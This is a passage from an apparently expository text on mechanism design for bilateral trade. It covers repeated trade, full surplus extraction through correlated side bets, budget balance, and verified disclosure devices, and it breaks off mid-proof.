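Suppose the seller can supply one unit of a service each period, and nobody can store it. Both parties value a gain of 1 next period at δ today, where the *discount factor* δ is between 0 and 1. The closer δ is to 1, the more patient they are.

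### How future gains pay for participation today

Assume first that *v* and *c* take fresh, independent values each period, uniform on [0,1]. As before, a fee of 1/12 from each side would cover the average deficit of Groves payments, but buyers with low values would refuse to pay it for a single trade. In repeated trade, a buyer who refuses also gives up all later trades. Each later period is worth 1/12 to the buyer on average, after the fee, so together they are worth δ/(1 − δ) × 1/12 today. A buyer who values today's unit at 0 pays 1/12 and gets nothing for it today, but still takes part if the later periods are worth at least 1/12, which is true when δ is at least 1/2.

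Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, prove that no mechanism of this kind works when the discount factor is below 1/2. This threshold holds for any distributions, provided that values are drawn afresh each period and the buyer's and seller's values have the same range. The budget balances only on average, so someone must cover the deficits in periods with large gains from trade.

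Skrzypacz and Toikka give a condition that also covers values that persist. Let *Y* be the total discounted gains from efficient trade over the whole relationship. Efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised trade is possible if and only if

min E[*Y* | buyer's initial information] + min E[*Y* | seller's initial information] ≥ E[*Y*].

This is the budget test applied to the relationship as a whole, and any shortfall is again the smallest subsidy that works.

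In the uniform example, E[*Y*] is 1/6 divided by 1 − δ. The most pessimistic buyer, whose value today is 0, expects no gain today but average gains from tomorrow on, for a total of δE[*Y*]. So does a seller whose cost today is 1. The condition is therefore 2δ ≥ 1, which again gives a threshold of 1/2.

Future trade can also replace the deposits that hold parties to an early agreement. Under the symmetric expected-externality mechanism, future trade is worth as much as the required deposit of 1/12 when the discount factor δ is 1/2. If the parties can leave after seeing both reports, future trade must be worth 3/4 to the seller, which requires a δ of 0.9. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's alternative two-party rule lowers the required δ to 0.75.

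### Values that persist

A buyer with a low value today is harder to persuade if the value is likely to stay low. Suppose that each party's type survives to the next period with probability γ, and otherwise takes a new value from the same uniform distribution. A buyer who starts at 0 still has that value *t* periods later with probability γᵗ, and so expects a gain of only (1 − γᵗ)/6 in that period. Adding up the discounted gains gives δ(1 − γ)/(1 − δγ) times the average buyer's expectation. The condition requires this fraction to be at least 1/2, which means that

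δ ≥ 1/(2 − γ).

At γ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.67, and at γ = 0.9 it is about 0.91. If values never change, no δ below 1 is enough, because the whole relationship is then like a single large trade. Below the threshold, repetition still reduces the subsidy, for example from 0.167 to about 0.071 per period at γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.8.

Trade can be efficient even when one party's type rarely changes, if the other's changes often enough. Skrzypacz and Toikka show that efficiency depends on the geometric mean of the two parties' probabilities of drawing a new type, which must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, a buyer who draws a new value with probability 0.02 can trade efficiently with a seller who draws a new cost with probability 0.62 or more.

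Persistence makes efficient trade harder because a party with a bad type keeps it. If types tend to reverse, efficient trade can be easier than if values are drawn afresh each period. Suppose there are only two periods, the parties do not discount the second, and a party whose type is *x* in the first always has type 1 − *x* in the second. The worst-off type is then 0.5, as when two equal partners dissolve a partnership, and the condition again holds with 1/12 per period to spare. With fresh values, the condition only just holds over two undiscounted periods.

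### Why trading more often may not help

Trading monthly instead of yearly brings the next trade closer, so the parties discount it less. But it also leaves less time for their values to change between trades, so a buyer with a low value expects more unprofitable trades in a row.

Suppose each party's value is redrawn at random times, on average λ times a year, and both parties discount the future at a rate of *r* per year. As trades become more frequent, the condition approaches λ ≥ *r*. If values last five years on average (λ = 0.2) and the discount rate is 10%, the condition narrowly fails when the parties trade once every five years and holds when they trade every year. If values last 20 years on average (λ = 0.05), it fails however often they trade. A low enough *r* would always satisfy the condition in this example. Skrzypacz and Toikka therefore warn against reading results for a δ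 close to 1 as results about frequent trade.

Patience also fails to remove the need for a subsidy if there is no limit to how bad a type can be. When values follow a bell-shaped distribution and drift back towards a long-run average, a buyer's value can start so far below the average that it takes arbitrarily long to return. The worst types then expect to gain almost nothing, and the subsidy needed for efficient trade equals the entire expected gain from trade, however patient the parties are. The best unsubsidised mechanism blocks sales with small gains, but it blocks fewer over time as the parties' initial types become less informative about their current ones.

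### Private knowledge of future values

A party may know something about its future types as well as its current one. For example, a buyer may know that their firm is leaving the market and will rarely value the service highly again.

In an example by Skrzypacz and Toikka, each party draws a new type every period and privately knows which distribution it draws from. The distributions average out to the uniform one. In the worst case for a buyer, the density falls linearly from 2 at a value of 0 to zero at a value of 1. This buyer expects to gain only 1/12 per period from tomorrow on, half the usual amount. A buyer and a seller who both face their worst case expect a combined δ/6 per period, less than the required 1/6 for every δ below 1. Efficient trade is therefore impossible however patient the parties are and however rare these worst cases are. If the density can slope only half as steeply,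 from 1.5 to 0.5, a δ of 2/3 is enough for efficient trade.

The same problem arises when each party privately knows how persistent its type is. For one natural family of processes, efficient trade is then exactly as hard as if everyone knew that both types were as persistent as possible.

### Paying for changes in expectations

Repetition also complicates the expected-externality mechanism, because the parties learn about each other as they trade. Athey and Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013) solves this problem for any number of parties and periods. An example from their 2007 draft illustrates the problem.

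A seller with productivity *a* can supply a quantity *x* at a cost of *x*²/(2*a*) in each of two periods. The buyer values each unit at 1 in the first period and at *w* in the second, and learns *w* between the two periods. The efficient quantity is *a* in the first period and *aw* in the second, so an efficient first trade reveals *a* to the buyer.

Suppose that *a* averages 0.5 but turns out to be 0.8, and that *w* is 1. The static mechanism charges the buyer the seller's average cost, calculated as though *a* were still unknown. The buyer then does best by reporting *w* as 1.6. The buyer receives 1.28 units instead of the efficient 0.8 and pays 0.64, although the units cost the seller 1.02. Basing the charge on the seller's reported *a* would make the buyer report honestly, but the seller receives the charge and could increase it by overstating *a* in the first period.

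Athey and Segal's mechanism instead charges the buyer for the *change* in the seller's expected cost that the buyer's report causes, which here is (*a*/2)(*w*² − E[*w*²]). This charge rises with *w* exactly as the seller's cost does, so the buyer reports honestly. Before the buyer learns *w*, the charge's expected value is zero whatever *a* the seller has reported, so the seller has no reason to lie to influence it.

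In each period of the general mechanism, each party's latest report changes the others' expected future payoffs, and the others pay that party the amount of the change. If a party is truthful, nobody can predict whether its next report will raise or lower those payoffs, so nobody can manipulate the average payment. The budget balances in every period. The mechanism requires independent types, and each party's payoff must not depend on what the others know.

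The parties can run this mechanism without a court or other enforcer if the relationship has no fixed end, they are patient enough, and their private information is not too persistent. As δ rises, the value of continuing grows without limit while the payments stay bounded, so the threat of ending the relationship becomes enough to make everyone pay.

Honesty is still each party's best choice only if the others are honest. *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* (Csóka, Liu and colleagues) describes a balanced alternative in which each party can guarantee itself a specific expected payoff by telling the truth. These guarantees add up to the largest total the group can expect.

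### Staying voluntary and balanced throughout

When the condition for efficient repeated trade holds, the parties can balance the budget in every period if they commit to the mechanism at the start, or they can stay free to leave in any period if an outsider covers temporary deficits. The condition does not guarantee that they can have both a balanced budget in every period and the freedom to leave. If the relationship has a known last period, they cannot have both, because the last period is a single trade and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to it.

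Without a fixed end, the parties can have both if the condition holds again after every possible history. Lamba (2022), in *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade*, proves that this is equivalent to using an intermediary who may also quit whenever it expects to lose money. In the uniform example, the condition is hardest to satisfy after the most favourable history, in which the buyer's last value was 1 and the seller's was 0. The large expected gains make the Groves deficit large, while a buyer whose value has just fallen to 0 expects to gain much less. The table gives the lowest δ that works.

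| Probability that a type survives | Balanced on average | Balanced in every period, with freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.997 |

For any persistence short of permanence, enough patience makes efficient trade possible. But for any fixed level of patience, enough persistence makes it impossible.

### A bank with limited funds

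The thresholds in the last column assume that neither party sees the other's report before making its own. If reports can leak, each party must do best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports, and Athey and Miller report that efficient trade with exact balance in every period is then impossible at any δ. This kind of honesty requires the two parties' payments to add up to the gain from trade, plus one amount that depends only on *v* and another that depends only on *c*. Exact balance requires that total to be zero for every pair of types, and no choice of the two amounts achieves this. Promising one party better terms later does not help, because if all later trades are efficient, the other party's terms must worsen by the same amount.

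In the uniform example, the parties can then do no better than a fixed price of 0.5, which captures 75% of the gains from trade however patient they are. Athey and Miller calculate that a fixed price is also best for many other distributions, and that where a more complex mechanism does better, the improvement is very small.

A shared bank account can recover most of the loss. Suppose the parties use Groves payments and each pays the fee of 1/12 per period. The account receives 1/6 in fees each period and pays out the gain from any trade. Its net change averages zero, but the balance follows a random walk, so it eventually passes any limit the bank sets.

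Athey and Miller keep the balance within limits by changing the rules as it moves. While the balance is moderate, trade is efficient and the payments push the balance toward the middle. When the account is nearly empty, the parties skip some worthwhile trades and make no withdrawals. When it is nearly full, they stop trading for a period and withdraw money. The bank charges no interest and breaks even on average, and the parties pledge collateral for what they borrow. The last column of the table gives the total value of present and future gains from efficient trade in the uniform example.

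| δ | Share of gains achieved | Collateral needed | Value of all gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 90.1% | 1.70 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 93.0% | 2.02 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 96.7% | 2.81 | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 98.9% | 4.30 | 3.33 |
| 0.99 | 99.998% | 15.88 | 16.67 |

The parties have to pledge collateral worth more than the gains from trade, except at the highest δ. Full efficiency is possible for some distributions, including the uniform one, but it requires a δ of at least 0.93 and far more collateral. At δ = 0.95, capturing the last 1.1% of the gains raises the collateral from 4.30 to 18.76. The bank also has to trust the parties not to collude, because they could agree to misreport and withdraw as much as possible every period.

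### When an intermediary helps

Lamba shows that when reports leak, an intermediary with ample funds can support efficient trade under the same condition as before, even if it is free to quit. The parties cannot do this alone. Each period, the buyer and seller each pay the intermediary a fee that depends only on the other's previous type, and the intermediary then makes Groves payments. In a two-type example with δ = 0.95, a single payment at the start would have to be 14 to 20 times the highest of these fees, which would exclude parties without much cash.

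An intermediary also helps when the parties see only whether they trade and what they pay. In the same example, the buyer's value is 0.05 or 1 and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.95. If the buyer pays the seller directly and the payment must not reveal any more about their types, every sale must have the same price. No single price allows every efficient sale, because the price must be at most 0.05 when the value and cost are both low and at least 0.95 when both are high. An intermediary can charge the buyer one amount and pay the seller another. Without an intermediary, the parties do better if they can see each other's reports at the end of each period, because prices can then vary with those reports.

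### Private arrival dates

These mechanisms all assume that everyone knows when the buyer and seller are ready to deal. In *Ready to trade?*, Garrett (2023) lets each party become ready at a random date known only to that party, and finds that the deficit returns.

A buyer with value 0 pays the fee of 1/12 per period because refusing would mean losing all future trades. But if the operator cannot tell when the buyer became ready, the buyer can stay silent today and join tomorrow as a newcomer, avoiding today's fee without losing any later trade. To prevent this, the mechanism must give every type enough from today's trade alone to make joining today worthwhile. In the uniform example, the operator therefore loses 1/6 on average in every period after both parties have arrived, whatever δ is.

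Garrett proves that when arrival dates are private, no dynamic mechanism for efficient bilateral trade has a smaller expected deficit than a series of separate one-period mechanisms. The deficit arises whenever the ranges of possible values and costs overlap in every period, even if parties who have joined cannot leave. Persistence no longer matters, because expected gains from later periods cannot induce the parties to participate today. Athey and Segal's result on self-enforcing mechanisms therefore does not extend to this setting.

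The result holds only if the parties cannot sign a contract before they are ready to trade. If they can sign one earlier, while neither has private information, the operator can charge them then and avoid the deficit.

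## Correlated information and full surplus extraction

In all the mechanisms so far, each party keeps an information rent because the operator cannot check one party's report against the other's. The operator can do this when the parties' types are correlated. For example, when two companies bidding for the same oil field have each tested the ground, a company with a promising result expects its rival's result to be promising too, even if it reports that its own was poor. The operator can therefore require any company that reports a poor result to take a bet on its rival's report that is fair only to a company whose result really was poor.

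In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) extended their 1985 work and showed the conditions under which a seller can use such bets to earn as much from an auction, on average, as if the seller knew every bidder's valuation. Economists call this *full surplus extraction*. It eliminates information rents, which also removes the obstacle to efficient bilateral trade.

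### How a side bet works

Suppose a seller has one unit for each of two buyers. Each buyer values a unit at 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the two valuations match with probability *q*. A price of 2 always sells both units, but it leaves a buyer who values a unit at 3 with a rent of 1.

To recover that rent, the seller adds a *side bet*, an extra payment that depends on the other buyer's report. On top of the price of 2, each buyer pays

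- −(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1), which is a refund, if the other buyer reports 2
- *q*/(2*q* − 1) if the other buyer reports 3.

A buyer who values the unit at 2 thinks the other does too with probability *q*, so the refund and the charge average to zero. A buyer who values it at 3 thinks the other also values it at 3 with probability *q*, so the bet costs 1 on average. Both types therefore expect to pay what the unit is worth to them and are just willing to join. Neither gains by lying, because a buyer's report affects only what the other buyer pays.

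At *q* = 0.9, the two amounts are −0.125 and 1.125. At *q* = 0.51, they are −24.5 and 25.5, although the unit is worth at most 3. When the two types hold almost the same beliefs, only a very large bet can cost one of them 1 more than the other. At *q* = 0.5, the valuations are independent, so both types hold the same beliefs and no bet can separate them.

### Which beliefs allow extraction

With more types, the seller can list each type's beliefs as a row of probabilities, one for each report the others might make. The rows are *linearly independent* if none is a weighted sum of the others, where weights can be positive or negative. If they are, the seller can use a single schedule of charges to take any chosen amount from each type on average, as in the example.

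*Convex independence*, a weaker condition, requires only that no row be a weighted average of the others with nonnegative weights. *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions* (Obara, 2003) states Crémer and McLean's theorem for this case. The seller can extract everything, whatever the valuations, if and only if beliefs are convexly independent. Honesty then has to be best only on average. The seller offers each type a separate bet that costs that type nothing on average but would cost any other type money on average. Raising the stakes far enough makes every lie unprofitable. The beliefs of four types about three possible reports can be convexly independent, but never linearly independent.

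If convex independence fails, whether full extraction is possible depends on the valuations. *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, by Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, studies a single bidder whose valuation is correlated with a signal that both sides see later, such as how often people click on an advertisement. Suppose the signal is good or bad, and three types of bidder put the chance of a good one at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the middle type's beliefs are the average of the other two. If the outer types value the advertisement at 2 and 3, the paper's conditions imply that full extraction is possible only when the middle type values it at 2.5 or more. Suppose the middle type's valuation is 2.4. If a bet charges this type 2.4 on average, the expected charges for the two outer types also average 2.4. Their valuations average 2.5, so at least one of them would expect to pay less than its valuation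 by imitating the middle type.

### One buyer and one seller

*Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) extended the method to continuous types and to bilateral trade. In one version, an outside operator gives the buyer and the seller each the whole gain from trade, as Groves payments do. Trade itself produces that gain once, so the operator has to pay only the second share. The operator then charges each side an entry fee that depends on the other's report and takes back nearly everything that side expects to gain. The two fees together bring in almost twice the gain, so the operator keeps nearly all of the gain after subtracting what it paid.

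*Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) sets out the payments for another version, which gives the whole gain to the seller. As under Groves payments, the seller receives the buyer's reported value if there is a sale, so the seller always does best to be honest. The buyer pays one amount if there is a sale and another if there is not, set so that an honest buyer's expected gain is zero.

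For this to work in the uniform example, *v* and *c* must be correlated. Let each remain uniform on [0,1], but give the pair the joint density 1 + θ(2*v* − 1)(2*c* − 1), where θ is between 0 and 1. The types are independent at θ = 0. When θ is positive, a buyer with a higher value expects the seller's cost to be higher. The table gives the payments for a buyer who values the good at 0.6.

| θ | Correlation between *v* and *c* | Buyer pays if there is a sale | Buyer pays if there is no sale |
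|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | −4.42 | 7.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | −49.42 | 74.88 |

At θ = 1, this buyer trades with a seller whose cost is 0.5. The buyer pays 0.08, the seller receives 0.60, and the operator adds 0.52. If the seller's cost is 0.7, they don't trade, and the operator keeps the 0.63 that the buyer pays. Across all pairs, the operator breaks even. The subsidy of 1/6 that efficient trade requires at θ = 0 therefore disappears for every positive θ.

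The incentive to report truthfully is weak. A buyer with value *v* who reports *r* expects to lose 2θ*r*(1 − *r*)(*v* − *r*)². At θ = 0.1, a buyer with value 0.6 who reports 0.5 loses 0.0005 on average, while an honest buyer's payment differs by 11.8 depending on whether a sale occurs. A small mistake about the odds of a sale would therefore matter more to the buyer than the penalty for lying.

These beliefs are not even convexly independent, because a buyer with value 0.5 holds the average of the beliefs held at 0.4 and 0.6. Efficient trade is still possible by a separate theorem of McAfee and Reny, which requires that buyers with higher values expect higher costs and that their beliefs change smoothly enough with their values.

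Whoever designs the mechanism decides who receives the surplus. At θ = 1, the average gain from trade is 0.133, and the seller gets all of it in this version. The buyer would prefer a fixed price of 0.5, which prevents some beneficial trades but gives the buyer 0.042 on average. *Dependence in Private Values and Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kosmopoulou, 2001) shows that efficient mechanisms of this kind allow any division of the surplus, so the parties can agree on a fairer version.

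### Balancing the budget every time

In these mechanisms, the seller in the auction or the operator in bilateral trade takes the other side of the bet. If the budget must balance exactly, one party's fine goes to another party, which then has a reason to misreport to make the first look dishonest.

Three or more parties can avoid this by betting in pairs on a third party's report. In *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004) score each party by the logarithm of the probability its reported type assigns to a third party's report. Reporting honestly maximises a party's expected score. Two parties forecast the same third party's report, and each receives its own score and pays the other's, so the payments cancel. The third party neither pays nor receives anything in that bet, so it has no reason to distort it.

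They also give a condition under which the parties can turn any truthful mechanism into one that balances the budget exactly. Nearly all priors meet this condition when there are finitely many types and at least three parties. It is less restrictive than the condition d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed in 1979, so the earlier condition was not necessary.

However, some types may expect to lose from these bets and refuse to join. *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2004) proves that efficiency, interim participation and exact balance are compatible for all valuations if and only if beliefs satisfy convex independence and a condition called *identifiability*. Identifiability requires that, whenever the pattern of reports differs from what the prior predicts, some party, when it reports a particular type,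 could not have caused the difference by lying alone. The mechanism can safely pay the fines to that party, while every honest type still breaks even on its bets. When both conditions hold, the parties can divide the surplus in any way among themselves, and even among their types.

With three or more parties, almost all priors satisfy both conditions, provided that no party has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. The exception is three parties with two types each, where Kosenok and Severinov find that 88% of priors are identifiable.

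They illustrate the result with two buyers, who each value the good at 1 or 20, and two sellers, who each value it at 0 or 19. If the values are independent and equally likely, efficient trade produces an average gain of 13.25. The information rents come to at least 14.25, so efficient trade needs a subsidy. The result changes if it becomes more likely that both buyers are at 20 and both sellers at 0, and less likely by the same amount that both buyers are at 1 and both sellers at 19. Any such change, however small, makes efficient, voluntary trade possible with an exactly balanced budget.

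When there are only two parties, they have no third party's report to bet on. According to d'Aspremont and colleagues, their balance condition holds in this case only if types are independent, so correlation makes exact budget balance harder. Kosenok and Severinov show that identifiability fails when both parties have the same number of types, and they conjecture that it always fails with two parties. But these results concern mechanisms that must work for every possible set of valuations, and a particular trade may be easier.

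In a simple example, a buyer values an item at 1 or 20 and the seller values it at 0 or 19. With probability *q*, both have their lower valuation or both have their higher one. The price is 1 when both are low, 19 when both are high, and 10 when the buyer's valuation is 20 and the seller's is 0. An honest buyer with a valuation of 20 gains 1 with probability *q* and 10 otherwise. Claiming a valuation of 1 would gain this buyer 19 with probability 1 − *q* and nothing otherwise, because there would be no trade. Honesty is therefore best if *q* is at least 0.9, and the seller's problem is symmetric. If *q* is below 0.9, no payment scheme can make efficient trade voluntary while the buyer's payment always equals the seller's receipt. If the two only have to be equal on average, any *q* other than 0.5 is enough.

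Kunimoto and Zhang (2026), in *The interplay of interdependence and correlation in bilateral trade*, also find, in a more general setting with two types on each side, that stronger positive correlation makes efficient trade with exact balance easier. They give a condition on expected welfare that is always necessary for exact balance, and is sufficient with two types per side but not with more.

### Losses, limited wealth and risk aversion

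Side bets require parties to accept losses in some cases. In the first example, a buyer who values the good at 2 expects to break even, but loses 1.125 one time in ten at *q* = 0.9. At *q* = 0.51, the same buyer loses 25.5 almost half the time. If buyers cannot pay that much, the seller must lower the stakes and leave them part of the rent. The last column below shows how much of the rent of 1 the seller can recover if no buyer may lose more than 1 and the seller still sells to everyone.

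| *q* | Charge if the other reports 2 | Charge if the other reports 3 | Rent recovered if losses cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.125 | 1.125 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.51 | −24.5 | 25.5 | 0.04 |

With this limit, slight correlation makes little difference. Buyers who use the same information, as copies of one AI model might, would be closer to the top row.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. The standard deviation of the bet for an honest buyer at 2 rises from 0.375 at *q* = 0.9 to 25 at *q* = 0.51. A risk-averse buyer wants compensation for that risk, and as *q* falls, the compensation soon exceeds the rent the bet recovers for the seller. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with proving that either limited liability or risk aversion prevents full extraction.

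Correlation can make matters worse than independence if nobody may ever lose by taking part. *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2023) studies this case with exact budget balance. It measures the total value the parties end up with, including the good's value to a seller who keeps it. When types are independent, a fixed price chosen for the distribution secures at least half of the maximum. When types are correlated, a fixed price guarantees no positive share, because the right price may change with the general level of valuations. A take-it-or-leave-it offer from the buyer still secures about 63%, since the buyer can adjust the offer to what their own value suggests about the seller's cost. No deterministic mechanism can guarantee more than about 74%.

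Adding traders does not remove the losses from side bets. Satterthwaite and colleagues extend McAfee and Reny's mechanism to many buyers and sellers. Each trader's valuation is the sum of a shared component and an independent, normally distributed one. They compare the extended mechanism with an ordinary double auction that sets a single price.

| Buyers and sellers on each side | Total gains from trade | Loss to each buyer who fails to trade | Largest possible deficit | Share of gains lost in the ordinary auction |
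|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 1.87 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 2.90 | 0.40 | 3.90 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 6.08 | 0.32 | 7.98 | 0.26% |
| 16 | 12.46 | 0.27 | 16.20 | 0.06% |

In a market of any size, half of the buyers fail to trade but still pay. With 16 traders on each side, those buyers lose 0.27 each to give the market as a whole an extra gain of 0.008. Very large deficits are rare, but to be certain of staying solvent, an operator needs reserves larger than the total gains from trade. For other distributions, a buyer who fails to trade can profit, so the mechanism may attract people who don't intend to buy.

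### How common such beliefs are

Convex independence holds for almost all priors with a fixed, finite number of types, provided no party has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. Some economists took this result to mean that private information is usually worthless to those who hold it, although in real markets it is often valuable.

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the result to the assumption of a fixed number of types. Suppose that under one prior, a buyer with value 2 and a buyer with value 3 have the same beliefs about everyone else. Any bet then costs both of them the same on average, so the buyer with value 3 keeps a rent. If this prior is mixed with one that allows full extraction, and buyers know which of the two applies, the mixture has more types but still includes these two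 buyers. Full extraction therefore fails, however unlikely the first prior is. Heifetz and Neeman conclude that full extraction is generically impossible once the set of possible priors includes all such mixtures.

Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong replied in 2013 that priors which allow full extraction are generic under a topological definition of "generic", even without a fixed number of types. The two sides disagree more about how to count priors than about what a seller could earn. If the situation that prevents full extraction is very unlikely, a seller may still collect nearly all the surplus.

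For a particular market, it matters more whether the same information determines both a party's valuation and its beliefs about other parties. Kosenok and Severinov defend this assumption for mineral rights, where one geological test shapes both, and for firms with private forecasts of demand. The assumption is less plausible when a buyer's valuation depends on personal taste and its beliefs about other buyers come from market research. Even where the assumption holds, ordinary auctions would fail to extract the full surplus, because bidders submit only a bid. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* shows that full extraction fails whenever the mechanism uses only part of the information in a bidder's type.

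### Spying and investment

Large bets make it valuable to know the other party's report in advance. In the first example, a buyer who could secretly learn the other buyer's valuation before deciding whether to join would join only when a refund was due. This would be worth 0.11 on average at *q* = 0.9 and 12.5 at *q* = 0.51. The mechanism is also vulnerable to coordination, because if both buyers report 2, each collects the refund.

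Obara analyses a mechanism in which parties can take hidden actions before they learn their types. In one example, two bidders can each pay to study the object for sale or pay the same amount to steal the other's findings. As the auction's stakes grow, each bidder's payment depends more on the other's report, and stealing becomes more profitable than studying the object.

Actions that change a party's own valuation cause a different problem. Suppose a buyer at 2 secretly spends 0.5 to raise the valuation to 3. The buyer's beliefs about the other buyer stay the same, so the side bet still costs nothing on average, and the buyer keeps a net gain of 0.5. Ruling out such cases requires that no type's beliefs be an average of the beliefs that other types or other actions would produce. Obara shows that this stronger condition does not hold generically. For almost all priors, the seller can still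 come arbitrarily close to full extraction by having the parties choose their actions partly at random and report both the action and the type.

### Estimating the correlation

The seller also has to know the parties' beliefs accurately. Suppose the seller in the first example sets the bet for *q* = 0.51. A buyer at 2 expects to lose 0.5 and refuses to join if the true figure is 0.50, as does a buyer at 3 if it is 0.52. At *q* = 0.9, the same 0.01 error creates an expected loss of only 0.0125.

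A seller can offer a discount to keep all buyers participating despite such errors, but needs more data when the correlation is weaker. For a discount of 0.05 to cover an error of one standard deviation, the seller needs data on about 60 past pairs of buyers at *q* = 0.9 and about 250,000 at *q* = 0.51.

More types mean more probabilities to estimate. Albert and colleagues suggest merging several values of the signal into one. This makes each estimate more precise but may leave fewer signal values than types, in which case linear independence fails. They give weaker conditions under which full extraction is still possible. They also report from earlier work that even slight uncertainty about a bidder's beliefs can leave the best mechanism no better than a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

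The seller needs less data if they already know that the true prior is one of a short list. Hu Fu, Nima Haghpanah, Jason Hartline and Robert Kleinberg showed in 2014 that the seller can then extract the full surplus with a limited number of samples, without first identifying the correct prior. The payments depend on both the samples and the bids, and the seller sets them so that the bets have the intended average payoff under every prior on the list.

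## Verified disclosure between programs

Side bets discourage lying by comparing one party's report with another's. If the parties can prove their types, the mechanism does not have to discourage lying. Suppose the buyer proves a value of 0.6 and the seller proves a cost of 0.5. They can trade at 0.55 and gain 0.05 each, without a subsidy. Information rents disappear because nobody can pass for another type, but the parties still need a reason to show their proof.

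### When parties disclose voluntarily

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that people may disclose everything they know even if nobody requires it. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods, and buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay for average quality, so the seller with the best good would gain by proving its quality. Buyers would then expect lower quality from the silent sellers, which would give the next best seller a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

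Unravelling can fail when the other side would use the proof to take the whole gain from trade. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies a buyer whose value is uniformly distributed on [0,1] and a seller who has zero cost and sets the price. A buyer who proves a value of 0.6 pays 0.6 and gains nothing. The table gives average gains.

| What the buyer proves | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
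|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| The exact value | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A range containing the value | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the last row, buyers with values above 0.5 prove that their value lies between 0.5 and 1, those with values between 0.25 and 0.5 prove that theirs lies in that range, and so on. The seller's most profitable price for each range is its lower end, so everyone buys. A buyer with a value of 0.3 pays 0.25, but without disclosure would face a price of 0.5 and not buy. A buyer with a value of 0.6 would like to claim the lower range but cannot prove it. If buyers can only prove their exact value or say nothing, the ability to prove it never makes any of them better off.

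Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, likewise find that an informed party facing someone with market power does best by disclosing only some of its information, which makes trade efficient. But Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, show that when full disclosure never benefits the informed party, equilibria can range from full disclosure to none, so proof alone does not guarantee efficiency. Disclosure can also fail because proof is costly or the other side is unsure whether any exists. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), if the cost of disclosure is random and an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists, full unravelling fails a standard test of whether an equilibrium is plausible.

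When both sides have private information, they can take turns disclosing it. In *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (Mao, Paes Leme and Wang, 2021), the buyer and seller exchange verifiable signals before the seller names a price. Either they reach efficient trade after a finite number of messages, or further messages keep improving the outcome. Two rounds are enough if the buyer has only two possible values. However, the parties agree on the rules before they learn their types, so the method still depends on early commitment.

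### Devices that disclose conditionally

Sometimes a party cannot prove one fact without revealing another. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of two countries that dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong.

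Suppose country 2's army would win a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A weak country 2 accepts any share of at least 0.2, but a strong one accepts only 0.6 or more. If country 1 thinks the chance that the army is strong is below 2/3, it does best to offer 0.2. A strong country 2 then fights, and the two sides together lose 0.2.

Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then offer 0.6, no more than a strong country 2 expects from war, and also attack the weak point. So a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out. It could safely admit them if country 1 had already bound itself to offer a strong opponent 0.7 and not to attack. Each side would then get 0.1 more than it expects from war. A weak country 2 would also like 0.7, but it cannot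 prove that it is strong.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each party learns its own type, and then all parties simultaneously submit *devices*. A device is a binding rule that determines which other parties learn the submitter's type and what action the submitter takes. Both can depend on the devices the others submit. A device can withhold the submitter's type but cannot misreport it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the possible equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet two conditions:

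- They are *feasible*, meaning that some joint plan based on everyone's true type produces them.
- They are *interim individually rational*, meaning that each type expects at least as much as it could secure if the others shared their information and did their best to hold its payoff down.

Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Françoise Forges proved a similar one in 2013 for devices that cannot verify types. Her theorem also requires the payoffs to be incentive compatible, a requirement that verified disclosure removes.

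In bilateral trade, the worst either party can do to the other is refuse to deal, so the second condition is the same as interim participation. In the uniform example, the parties can plan to trade whenever *v* exceeds *c*, at the price halfway between them. A buyer expects to gain *v*²/4 and a seller (1 − *c*)²/4, and together they get the full average gain from trade, 1/6. If the parties reported their types without verification, this plan would fail because buyers would understate their values, as they do with sealed offers. A buyer's device cannot understate the value, and if it withholds the value, the seller's device will not trade.

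To prove the theorem, suppose that everyone submits a device with three rules:

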